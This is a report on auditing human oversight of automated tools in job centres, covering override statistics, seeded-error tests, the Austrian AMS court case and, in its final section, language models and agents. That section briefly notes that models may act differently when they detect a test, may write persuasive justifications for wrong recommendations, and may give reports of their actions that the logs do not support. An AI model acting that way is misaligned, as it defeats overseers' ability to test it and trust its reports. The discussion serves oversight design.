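EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS accepts that the officers may have trusted the tool but questions how independently they made their decisions. How to interpret the 95% figure depends on the tool's error rate. Overriding 5% of recommendations could correct every error if the tool was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of them if it was wrong in 20%.

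A high override rate can also be evidence against the system. The EDPS checklist advises organisations not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly, and the ICO makes a similar point about decisions that reviewers regularly change when people challenge them. In a job centre, however, frequent overrides may mean that counsellors have a different aim from the one the tool was designed for.

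### Step 3: split the rate

In the *Prediction versus discretion* data, counsellors mostly went along with the tool when it recommended independent search, overriding 9.3% of 118,618 recommendations. But when it recommended a programme, they overrode 53.7% of 12,087. The average override rate of 13.5% obscures this difference. It is close to the lower figure because nine in ten recommendations were for independent search.

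The auditor also needs the counts. About 11,000 overrides sent someone to a programme and about 6,500 left someone to search alone, so overrides gave people extra help more often than they took it away. The service had recorded only 3,161 reasons for the 6,500, so more than half of them appear to be people whom the tool recommended for intensive support and who had not started anything within three months. Some of these people may have been waiting for a place, in which case their overrides were not disagreements with the tool.

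The direction of overrides matters legally when British employers use automated recruitment tools. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes managers who weighed up high-scoring candidates but only glanced at low-scoring ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even if the same manager reviewed other candidates properly. Suppose a tool rates 200 applicants green, 200 amber and 600 red, and a manager overrides 60 greens, 40 ambers and no reds. The overall override rate is 10%, which looks healthy, but the 600 applicants rated red may have had no real review.

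Comparing override rates between groups of affected people can mislead unless the auditor also separates the overrides by direction. Swedish counsellors overrode 13.5% of recommendations for men and 13.4% for women, which looks even-handed. The next table combines these rates with the share of each group that the tool recommended for a programme and the share that counsellors sent to one. The results are approximate because Rambjer adjusted the published shares for the change in cut-offs.

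| Group | Override rate | Sent to a programme against the recommendation, per 100 people | Left to search alone against the recommendation, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13.5% | 10 | 4 |
| Women | 13.4% | 8 | 5 |
| Natives | 12% | 9 | 3 |
| Immigrants | 18% | 9 | 9 |

Counsellors overrode the tool at almost the same rate for men and women, but they gave men more extra places and withheld fewer from them. The higher override rate for immigrants does not by itself show that counsellors treated them differently. The tool recommended programmes to immigrants more than twice as often as to natives, and counsellors overrode recommendations for a programme much more often than recommendations against one.

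Auditors who compare individual reviewers have to allow for chance. The Swedish counsellors handled about 147 of these decisions each. If they all had the same underlying override rate of 13.5%, about 95% of them would show rates between 8% and 19%, and chance would put the other 45 or so of the 892 outside that range. Having no overrides in 20 cases is unremarkable, but if a counsellor has none in 147 comparable cases, the auditor should read a sample of that person's decisions.

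Reasons take more work to audit. In 86% of the Swedish records with a reason, the counsellor had typed an explanation instead of choosing one of eight categories, and somebody had to read and classify these by hand. So many typed answers suggest the list did not fit the cases well. A longer list would be quicker to analyse than typed explanations but easier to game, since counsellors soon learn which code nobody questions.

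An auditor can look for gaming by checking codes that refer to a verifiable fact. Among people whom Swedish counsellors left to search alone on the grounds that they had a job or were due to start one, about 79% were in full-time work within six months. Counsellors did not necessarily make up jobs for the rest, because the code also covered part-time work. But if use of the code doubled and that share fell to 60%, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for evidence of the job in a random sample of cases. Codes such as "good prospects" can't be checked against a fact, so a colleague has to read the notes.

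The service should choose its main comparisons before it looks at the data. An auditor who tries 20 unrelated splits will find, on average, one difference that looks statistically significant even if no real differences exist.

### Step 4: test whether reviewers notice mistakes

Override records reveal little about the errors that everyone missed. The auditor can measure those with seeded errors. EDPS gives the example of airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether they spotted each one. EDPS values this mainly as a way to keep people alert when real threats are rare.

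When a job centre plants mistakes in cases to test its counsellors, it should use only mistakes that a careful counsellor could find, such as a wrong end date for the last job or a recommendation that belongs to another person. A forecast that later turned out badly doesn't show whether the counsellor was paying attention. Two specialists should agree on the right answer beforehand. The test must also include some cases without mistakes, because otherwise a counsellor who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

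The number of cases determines what the auditor can conclude. If reviewers catch a share $c$ of such mistakes, the chance that they miss all $n$ of them is

$$(1-c)^n$$

Suppose they catch none out of 30. The highest catch rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

$$c = 1-0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

The true catch rate could therefore be as high as about 10%. With no catches in 10 cases, it could be 26%. A middling result is less precise. For example, 15 catches out of 30 would fit any true rate from about 31% to 69%. To get within 10 points either way, the auditor needs nearly 100 cases. If 50 counsellors each check ten records a day and one record in 100 is a test, collecting that many takes about four weeks. The auditor should spread the tests across many counsellors, because 100 cases given to three people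 would mostly show how well those three perform.

Frequent tests can also overstate the share of mistakes that reviewers normally catch, because reviewers who see a planted mistake every morning will look harder than those who see a real one twice a year. To measure the normal rate, a service has to either keep the tests rare or run them permanently so that the extra alertness becomes normal.

Seeding mistakes in live cases raises an ethical problem. If the auditor changes Marta's record and her counsellor doesn't notice, she could lose a place on a course because of the audit. The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, which makes false entries in live records hard to defend. The EDPS checklist supports regular tests only where they harm neither the reviewers' performance nor the people concerned.

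Testing with copied cases avoids most of the danger. The auditor copies a closed case, changes the identifying details, plants a mistake and puts the copy in the queue for checking. The software blocks any letter, payment or booking that would follow, and leaves the copy out of the official statistics. Counsellors should know that the service runs these tests, but not which cases are tests, and should learn the result soon afterwards.

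Copies can test only the work that counsellors do from the file. They cannot show whether a counsellor would have discovered Marta's job offer, because there is nobody to interview. The service could send a trained actor to a small number of meetings, but this would take up appointments that real jobseekers could have used. It could also put the mistake in a real case and have the software reveal and correct it as soon as the counsellor confirms a decision. This is safer before a meeting than during one, when the jobseeker may already have heard the wrong recommendation.

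A blind second review finds mistakes that occur naturally. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which the second person sees the first person's decision, from parallel checks, in which both assess the case without knowing the other's decision. Parallel checks are better for an audit because the second reviewer cannot defer to the first decision.

Suppose the second reviewer finds 20 real errors in a sample, and the first had caught eight of them. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is then 40%. This estimate assumes that the two reviewers notice errors independently. In practice both will tend to miss the difficult ones, so the true rate is probably lower.

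The second reviewer can also work without the system's recommendation, to show how much it influences people. Counsellors differ among themselves, so the audit should compare this result with how often two reviewers disagree when neither sees the recommendation. If second reviewers choose a different group from the first in 25% of cases, but two reviewers without the recommendation disagree in 22%, the recommendation explains very little of the disagreement. The second reviewer also needs the notes from the meeting, or sound overrides based on private information will look like errors.

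The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of decision logs to sample. A flat 10% sample works badly where overrides are rare. If 0.6% of 10,000 cases were overrides, the sample would contain 1,000 cases but only about six overrides. The auditor could instead take all 60 overrides and a random 500 agreements, then give each agreement more weight when calculating overall figures. Auditing a sample, however large, does not replace an individual's right to have a decision reviewed. The ICO is explicit that spot checks do not satisfy that right, because the person affected has not asked for them.

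### Step 5: find out whether overrides helped

Catching planted mistakes would show that counsellors can find faults, but their real overrides might still do harm. Because of the selective labels problem, a simple comparison of outcomes can't show whether they do.

The best solution is to assign cases to counsellors at random, then compare the clients of frequent and rare overriders. Rambjer fitted the equation

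$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1D_i+\beta_2A_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if jobseeker $i$ found full-time work and 0 if not. $D_i$ is the counsellor's override rate, calculated without jobseeker $i$ so that one unusual case cannot affect both sides of the equation. $A_i$ is the share of the counsellor's other cases that the tool recommended for independent search, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else. $\beta_1$ measures the effect of overriding, provided that counsellors affect jobseekers' prospects only through the decision the auditor is studying. This assumption was plausible in Sweden. In a service where counsellors also coach jobseekers, frequent overriders might be better coaches, and $\beta_1$ would then include the effect of their coaching.

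The Swedish estimate for $\beta_1$ at six months was −0.105, which gives the fall of 1.4 percentage points at the average override rate. Even with more than 130,000 decisions, the estimate is rough, with a margin of error that puts the fall between about 0.4 and 2.4 points. A service with a tenth as many decisions would have a margin of more than three points either way and could not detect an effect of this size.

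The Swedish data were not enough to determine which direction of override caused the harm. Overrides that sent someone to a programme seemed to lower their chance of full-time work within six months by 16 percentage points, while overrides that left someone to search alone seemed to raise it by 12. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect.

Most services do not assign cases at random, but many could do so by letting the booking system allocate appointments. A service that cannot do this could draw lots when a counsellor records that either decision would be reasonable. Drawing lots would be fair when places are scarce, but the results would apply only to close cases.

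Even without randomisation, the auditor can check the facts behind overrides, have colleagues judge the reasoning, and track the people whom counsellors left to search alone. If most of them found work, the counsellors' forecasts about them were probably sound. But that does not show that a programme would have been useless to them, or that the places went to the right people.

Comparing results before and after a rule change often fails to show what caused a difference. Sweden's April 2023 reform changed both the tool and counsellors' freedom to override it, so if employment rose afterwards, an auditor could not tell which change had caused the rise. A service that wanted to learn from such a reform would introduce the two changes separately, in randomly chosen offices.

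### Step 6: act on the findings

The EDPS checklist calls for root-cause analysis after a failure, so that organisations don't simply blame the person who made the last decision. The same symptom can have several causes, and combining the results of the earlier steps helps to tell them apart.

| Finding | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors in every office miss planted wrong dates | The screen hides the inputs | Show the dates, and have software flag impossible ones |
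| Counsellors catch fewer mistakes on busy days | Workload | Limit the number of reviews per day |
| Similar offices override in opposite directions | Unclear instructions | State the aim and discuss sample cases |
| One reason explains many overrides and usually proves right | The model lacks a fact | Collect it at registration |
| Visible errors are common even when reviewers catch most of them | A faulty model or faulty data | Withdraw the system until someone has repaired it |

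These are inferences, so a service should test a response before relying on it. If catch rates fall on busy days, for example, it could first limit reviews in a randomly chosen half of its offices.

A service can withdraw a system more easily if it sets the conditions for doing so before anyone has a reason to defend the purchase. It might decide to suspend the scores if a blind review finds visible errors in more than 5% of recommendations, or if counsellors catch fewer than half of the planted mistakes that would deny somebody help. The right thresholds depend on how much harm an error does. Counsellors should also be able to trigger an earlier check. EDPS recommends that operators have a formal power to halt a system they suspect of a systematic fault, without risk of reprisal.

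The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft gives the example of a reviewer who notices that an algorithm flags people with a certain level of education unusually often. The reviewer's warning is useful, but the organisation is still responsible for investigating it. A service can show how it handled each warning by recording who received it, what they checked and what they changed.

The EDPS also advises organisations to reassess their oversight whenever they update the system, because an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete. The audit then has to start again with fresh cases. To show that a new screen has raised the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the auditor would need about 95 seeded errors before the change and another 95 after it.

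## Deciding when individual review cannot be the main safeguard

A service can improve its screens, training and workloads and still find at the next audit that its counsellors miss most of the errors they are meant to catch. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments should expect this from the start. He examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms case by case. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person deciding, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has three steps.

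1. People mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them.
2. Requiring oversight anyway makes flawed systems look safe to adopt, and shifts the blame for harm from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the staff who operate it.
3. An agency should therefore have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or an elected body approves it.

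### Whether people can do the job

Green's evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments and American courts. People in the experiments judged the quality of algorithmic advice badly and usually overrode it in the wrong cases. Explanations sometimes made them trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Green also sees a built-in difficulty in buying algorithms because they predict better than staff and then asking the same staff to check the predictions.

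Job-centre results also suggest that individual review is a weak safeguard, but the causes seem to differ. Most Swedish counsellors did worse than their tool in 2022, and Polish counsellors hardly ever overrode theirs. But the Polish counsellors had very little time, and the Dutch experiments found no automation bias. Saying that people cannot oversee these tools is therefore too strong, since many reviewers never had a fair chance to try. Green partly concedes this when he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question and cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

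The built-in difficulty is also less serious than it sounds, because a reviewer who predicts worse than the tool can still know something the tool doesn't, as the German forecasts of 2012 and 2013 showed. The gain from that knowledge was small, though, and a weaker version of Green's first step still holds. A service has little reason to assume that its reviewers will catch errors until it has tested them.

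Even an excellent reviewer would miss some failures. If Marta's 23% is exactly right, her counsellor will find nothing to correct, but the Austrian rule that concentrates support on the middle group may still send help to people who gain less from it than others would. A counsellor can move Marta to another group but has no power to change the rule.

Bias can be just as hard for one counsellor to see. Suppose a model wrongly puts 15% of women and 10% of men in the bottom group. A counsellor with 50 clients of each sex would meet about seven or eight wrongly placed women and five wrongly placed men. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the counsellor would first have to know which placements were wrong. Across 10,000 people of each sex, the numbers would be about 1,500 and 1,000, a gap that chance can't explain.

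### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Green's best example of false comfort is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless.

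Green illustrates the shift of blame with a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

In these cases, officials and judges used human oversight as a defence. Green does not compare places with and without an oversight requirement, so the cases do not show that agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. An online experiment published in 2021 supports part of the claim, since people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was involved.

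Discretion might also make staff more willing to accept a tool, since people who can ignore it have less reason to oppose it. Some French advisers did ignore their profiling tool, but this is at best indirect evidence, because it concerns how advisers used the tool rather than why anyone accepted it. Discretion also doesn't always protect a tool from its critics, as the repeal of Poland's scheme showed.

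### Austria's three groups in court

Green also cites Austria's employment service, the AMS, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. The courts spent five years considering how much weight to give the "second opinion" description.

The service began developing the system in 2016, piloted it from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for counsellors from January 2021. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the bottom group could still get 90–95% of support measures but not expensive specialist training. Internal guidelines told counsellors to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision themselves.

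| Date | Body | Outcome | View of the counsellors' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned the system from 1 January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis by then | Internal guidelines do not guarantee that counsellors decide |
| 18 December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Annulled the ban | Counsellors have the final say, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply |
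| 21 December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Annulled that judgment and sent the case back | A final say does not settle the matter |
| 1 September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Annulled the ban again | Counsellors play a substantive part |

The authority had opened its inquiry on its own initiative, so no jobseeker needed to complain first. It argued that no statute specifically allowed this kind of profiling, that the guidelines did not bind the service, and that nobody outside it could enforce them. It added that meetings had become shorter and counsellors might simply adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court replied in 2020 that routinely adopting the score would be a misuse of the system, but that this was a separate question from whether the system was lawful.

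Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), waited for the SCHUFA ruling and decided two weeks after it. The court rejected the authority's argument about the general legal basis because the employment service's statute described its task and the permitted data clearly enough. But it shared the authority's concern about Article 22. If the score largely determines a jobseeker's group, and the group significantly affects that person, then calculating the score is itself an automated decision, even if a counsellor formally makes the final decision.

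The judges reasoned that the score could be decisive even if training and written instructions showed that counsellors did not rely on it alone. The lower court therefore had to establish which other factors counted and how much, and how counsellors were supposed to use the score. This mattered because the judges could see nothing in the employment service's statute that would authorise an automated decision. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads SCHUFA as confirming that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. On that reading, a decisive score would have been unlawful even if every jobseeker had been content with it.

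In 2025 the lower court found that the score was not decisive. PPC Land reports that it relied on these arrangements:

- Counsellors always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects.
- Training told them to look for things the algorithm left out, such as motivation, debt, housing and detailed qualifications.
- They could change the result, and had to when their own assessment differed. The software could not then overwrite the change.
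- They could see an explanation of each classification, and ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check a doubtful one.
- The service monitored changes, so that it could step in if counsellors accepted results routinely.
- Each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). No ruling on the tool seems to have followed by early December 2026. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on Article 22 in a case about credit scores.

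Eurofound describes the 2025 decision as supporting continued use of the tool, but the tool no longer exists. Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the service had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million, and would not revive the project.

### How good the proof was

The court's list, much like Article 14, consists almost entirely of abilities and procedures. PPC Land's account mentions no override rate, no test of whether counsellors noticed errors and no measure of how much the score influenced their decisions. The deletion presumably destroyed the pilot's records, so by 2025 the court could hardly have asked for them. It found "no indications" that counsellors would treat the score as decisive, so in effect the critics had to prove that oversight would fail.

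The difference in monitoring is the most persuasive evidence. Polish counsellors knew that the ministry could inspect the profiles they changed, whereas the Austrian service watched for counsellors who never changed anything. But the Austrian system never went into compulsory national use, so nobody knows whether managers would have acted on what they saw.

The ruling also settled only whether counsellors make the decisions. Before the ruling, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) saw risks to transparency and procedural fairness as well, and giving counsellors full authority doesn't remove those risks. The judges didn't have to consider whether putting the most effort into the middle group was good policy.

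The Austrian service faced a version of the Wisconsin problem. A score that influenced nobody would have been a waste of €2.5 million, and a decisive one would have been illegal. The lawful range lies between the two, and a service can measure where it stands if counsellors record their own view first. Suppose they do so in 1,000 cases and disagree with the score in 250. If they give way in 100 of these, the score has changed 10% of decisions and lost most of the disputes. If they give way in 240, it has changed 24% of decisions and won almost every dispute, which looks decisive. (No court has adopted this test, and the numbers are invented.)

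### Who should have to prove that oversight works

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency before it uses the system. He first asks whether an algorithm belongs in the decision. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how much the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open and rigorous tests.

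| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with an algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or wholly decides | People decide, with an algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm has to test the combination, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with the staff who will use it. The agency publishes the results, and an elected or otherwise accountable body approves or rejects the plan. The model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

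A job-centre score is hard to place on the grid because it is often used both to sort people by risk, which needs little discretion, and to choose a course for Marta, which needs a lot. The grid works better if the service applies it to each use of the score separately.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports Green's demand for evidence but cautions that testing requires agreement on what a good result is. Agreement is easy enough where the aim is to avoid deaths and injuries, but much harder for fairness, and a written justification can give an illusion of certainty about values. A job centre would face this problem because it has to decide how to weigh need against benefit before it can call any reviewer's decision an error.

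Under Green's default, people decide alone if an agency cannot prove its case for using an algorithm, and nobody has to prove that they decide well. The German counsellors' unaided forecasts were only somewhat better than predicting that everyone would find a job. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the status quo. A fair version of his rule would require agencies to test the existing procedure and the proposed one on the same cases and publish both results.

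### Laux's checks on the overseers

Laux accepts that overseers will often lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes to plan for it. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is made, such as counsellors, from people who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. His six principles come from democratic theory, which treats distrust of officials as a reason to build good institutions. In a job centre they might look like this:

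- **Justification:** the service publishes evidence that its counsellors and auditors are competent.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide the cases where an error would do most harm.
- **Limited powers:** no single audit body has a monopoly, and such bodies can check one another.
- **Accountability:** jobseekers can appeal, and overseers may be liable for negligence.
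- **Transparency:** the service publishes how it oversees the system and how well its overseers perform.

Laux acknowledges the trade-offs. For example, rotation protects independence but reduces expertise, and groups can amplify their members' mistakes. The six principles are reasoned proposals that nobody has tested together on the oversight of an AI system.

The effect of collective decisions depends heavily on the voting rule. Take the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones, with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. Alone, this reviewer raised the error rate to 6.75%. Suppose three such reviewers work independently and a majority can override. The chance that they correct an error is

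$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

and the chance that they overturn a correct recommendation falls to about 0.7%. The error rate drops to 2.4%. If any one of the three can override, they correct 94% of errors but overturn 14% of correct recommendations, and the error rate climbs to 13.9%.

Majority voting does not make up for weak reviewers. If each catches only 40% of errors, a majority of three catches 35%. That calculation assumes reviewers make mistakes independently, but colleagues with the same training and the same screen tend to miss the same things, so any real gain from voting would be smaller than the formula predicts. Three reviewers also cost three times as much as one, which few services could afford except for serious refusals.

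### What other safeguards catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch that a reviewer of single cases cannot | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | A bad target, weak predictions, gaps between groups | Changes in the labour market or in staff behaviour after launch |
| Limiting the system to offers of help | Nothing, but errors do less harm | People passed over when places are scarce |
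| Appeal by the person affected | Wrong facts that only that person would recognise | Errors in the person's favour, and people who do not know they can appeal |
| Outside audit | Patterns across many cases, and faults that managers would rather not find | Private information about individuals |
| Not using the system | All errors that the system would have caused | Errors in whatever replaces it |

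The Fribourg pilot of 2013–2014 shows why testing has to come first. Its forecasts were very poor, but counsellors rated most of them as realistic. Testing the forecasts against completed unemployment spells would have exposed the problem, although the service would have had to wait for enough spells to end.

Limiting a system to offers works only if everyone keeps what they would have had without it. Austria's design did not meet that condition, because people placed in the bottom group lost access to some training. When the budget is fixed, offering a place to one person can also mean refusing another. Using a score to rank 150 people for 100 places means turning down 50 of them. Sanctions are a clearer case, because they take money from people who may have little, and a forecast of someone's job prospects is not evidence that they broke a rule.

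Green points out that appeals put the work on people who have already been harmed. Many of them lack the knowledge or means to appeal. A service can help by sending every serious refusal for a second look without waiting for a request. Appeals can still correct mistakes that no test on past data would find, such as the wrong date for Marta's last job.

An outside body can question the whole scheme, as Austria's data protection authority did before the national launch. The authority examined the legal basis, but a service also needs someone outside to check accuracy and fairness. Its ban was also too broad. Stopping the system while keeping the pilot's records under restricted access would have protected jobseekers and preserved the evidence.

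### A decision procedure

A service can combine these safeguards in five steps. The order is an inference from the evidence, and nobody has tried all five steps together.

1. State the aim, and check that the score measures something close enough to it. If it doesn't, change the score or drop the system.
2. Check that the use is lawful, and compare the system with the existing procedure on past cases, overall and for each group. If it does no better, don't use it.
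3. List the ways it could fail, and mark those that a person could notice in a single case. Give the others to testing and outside audit.
4. Test reviewers at their normal workload, and work out how much harm would remain after review and appeal.
5. If too much would remain, take away the system's power to cause it. Otherwise go ahead, with notice to jobseekers, a route of appeal and a date for the next audit.

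Suppose an employment service uses a tool to offer 500 extra coaching places while everybody keeps their standard support. Past cases show that the tool finds people at risk better than first come, first served. It is less clear whether coaching helps those people most, so the service allocates some places by lottery to find out. In tests, counsellors catch only 40% of visible errors. The service can still go ahead, because someone the tool wrongly passes over loses the chance of a place but is no worse off than before. Outside auditors check for gaps between groups, and counsellors give out 50 of the places on their own judgement, using private information.

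Suppose the service uses the same score to bar people from expensive training. It refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If counsellors catch 40% of these errors, 60 people are still wrongly refused. If a tenth of those people appeal and half of the appeals succeed, three more get their training and 57 still don't. To reduce that number to ten by review alone, counsellors would have to catch 90% of the errors, more than twice the share they caught in the test.

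This use fails at the fourth step, so the service should remove the automatic bar. A counsellor who has not seen the score could use published criteria to assess anyone who asks for the training. The coaching tool would need the same treatment if the service paid for the 500 coaching places by cutting support for people with other scores.

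## Applying the lessons to language models and AI agents

The job-centre tools described so far produced a score, a category or a suggested programme. A service could now give Marta's counsellor a language model, which writes text in response to instructions. The model might read Marta's file and interview notes, then draft a two-page plan with a course, deadlines and a letter explaining them. Or the service could use an AI agent, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as running code or using websites. The agent might compare courses, fill in the enrolment form, email the training provider and update Marta's record before her counsellor has opened the file.

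Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programmers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers use of its Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Programmers can test code before they use it, and can usually restore the old version if it fails. A counsellor cannot test or undo a letter that has already refused someone a course. If people struggle to review code properly, they will probably struggle to review an agent's work in a job centre too, but success with code may not carry over.

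### The conditions behind the lessons

The table names the condition that each job-centre lesson relied on and judges whether it still holds. The judgements are inferences.

| Lesson | Condition in the job centre | Language model that advises or drafts | Agent that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the reviewer's job | The reviewer knows or can find out something the system lacks | Partly holds: the reviewer can type much of it into the instructions | Partly holds: new facts can arrive while the agent is working |
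| Make disagreement affordable | The decision waits for the reviewer, who picks from a few categories | Weakens: correcting a draft takes longer than accepting it | Fails for approval of every step, but can hold for a few important ones |
| Watch blame | A supervisor can see who departed from what | Weakens: the final text mixes the work of both | Holds, but one person may answer for hundreds of steps |
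| Test explanations | The explanation has a fixed form, so a test applies to later cases | Mostly fails: the model writes a new argument each time | Fails for the agent's own report, holds for a log of its actions |
| Audit overrides | The system and the reviewer use the same categories | Holds only with a new definition of "override" | Needs a new definition, and the audit may come too late |

Private information is less of an obstacle for a language model than for a profiling score. A language model can read the notes that counsellors type after an interview, which Bulgaria's tool ignores. If the notes mention Marta's job offer, the model's draft can take account of it, and the counsellor doesn't have to override the draft. The counsellor still has to supply whatever nobody has written down, and ask the questions that bring it out.

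### When the system is more accurate than its reviewer

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, which becomes harder as the system improves. But comparing the average accuracy of the reviewer and the system can be misleading for a language model, because checking is often easier than writing, provided there is something to check against. A counsellor who could not have written Marta's plan can still open the training provider's website and see that the course starts in March, not January. A forecast of unemployment offers little to check against until months have passed, so in this respect a drafted plan suits human review better than a profiling score does.

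Experts could still find plenty to correct in AI models' work in late 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

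The gap is closing quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had put the two leading models at 65% in October, so the best model's shortfall roughly halved within a month. Epoch's graders, who knew the work well and were looking for faults, still found some, but a counsellor with 234 clients might not.

Those faults are becoming harder to describe in a training course. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that the remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. A service can easily teach counsellors to check dates and sources, but will find it much harder to teach them to notice when an accurate, well-written plan deals with the less important of Marta's two problems.

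### What counts as an override

An override is easy to see when a counsellor changes "bottom group" to "middle group", but harder to identify when a counsellor edits a two-page draft, because the amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether the decision changed. Deleting the word "not" can turn a refusal into an acceptance, while rewriting every paragraph in a friendlier tone may make no practical difference to Marta. A workable definition would count an override whenever the reviewer changes what will happen to the person or what the person learns about it.

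To apply this definition, a service could list the decisions in each draft, such as the course, its start date, the number of job applications Marta must send each month and any warning about sanctions. An auditor would then compare the draft with the final version on each point. This comparison will miss omissions, because if the draft never mentions her payroll certificate, the counsellor has no statement to correct. A second reader who works from the file without seeing the draft is more likely to notice the omission.

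The service also has to choose a unit to count. Suppose that a plan contains 20 statements, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that errors occur independently. The chance that the whole plan is right is

$$0.98^{20}\approx0.67$$

A third of the plans therefore contain at least one mistake, although 98% of the statements are correct. If the counsellor corrects one statement in each faulty plan, the override rate is 33% by plan and about 1.7% by statement. An inspector who compares two offices needs to know that both calculate the rate by plan or both by statement.

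Polish counsellors could avoid an open override by changing the answers they entered. A counsellor using a language model can do this more easily, by rewording the request until the draft matches what they already wanted and then accepting it unedited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research by Duma and colleagues, who found that people handling AI-written code changes often steered the agent instead of reviewing the code independently. Steering is a sensible way to add information that only the counsellor has, but the resulting draft is no longer a second opinion. The service should keep the instructions and discarded drafts so that an auditor can tell what happened.

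An agent's reviewer can refuse permission for an action, interrupt the work, reverse a result or take over the task, but these interventions don't always express disagreement. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If those shares applied to users who interrupt 9% of Claude's stretches of work, about 3% of the stretches would end with context or a correction. The shares are approximate because Claude classified the reasons.

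### When the system writes its own justification

The Portuguese trial found that a list of factors could make counsellors' assessments worse, even though a formula had produced the list. A language model can also write an argument for its recommendation in the vocabulary of the counsellor's profession. It can argue as fluently for a wrong recommendation as for a right one, and the argument may not describe how the model arrived at the recommendation. A counsellor who judges the recommendation by how sensible the argument sounds is partly judging the writing.

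A service that tests a fixed display learns something about every later case that uses it, but a language model writes a new justification for each case, so the service would have to test many of them. Seeded errors should include wrong dates, but also wrong recommendations supported by the best arguments the model can produce. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, so good test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in ordinary use.

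Some justifications are much easier to check than others. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one programmer described checking an AI reviewer's comment on a line of code either by opening the code at that line and reaching an independent conclusion or by asking follow-up questions. If the programmer puts those questions to the same model, the answers are only more text from the source being checked. Marta's plan should therefore point to things her counsellor can open, such as the entry in her file and the provider's course page.

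A second AI model can check far more drafts than a person can, but it may share the first model's weaknesses. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Before a service uses one model to check another, it should measure how many deliberately planted errors the checker catches, as it would for a counsellor.

When an agent reports that Marta's enrolment is complete, the log of its actions and the provider's confirmation are better evidence than the report, because they show what was sent and received. The reviewer's screen should draw on those records directly and mark any part of the agent's report that they do not support.

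### When output outruns review

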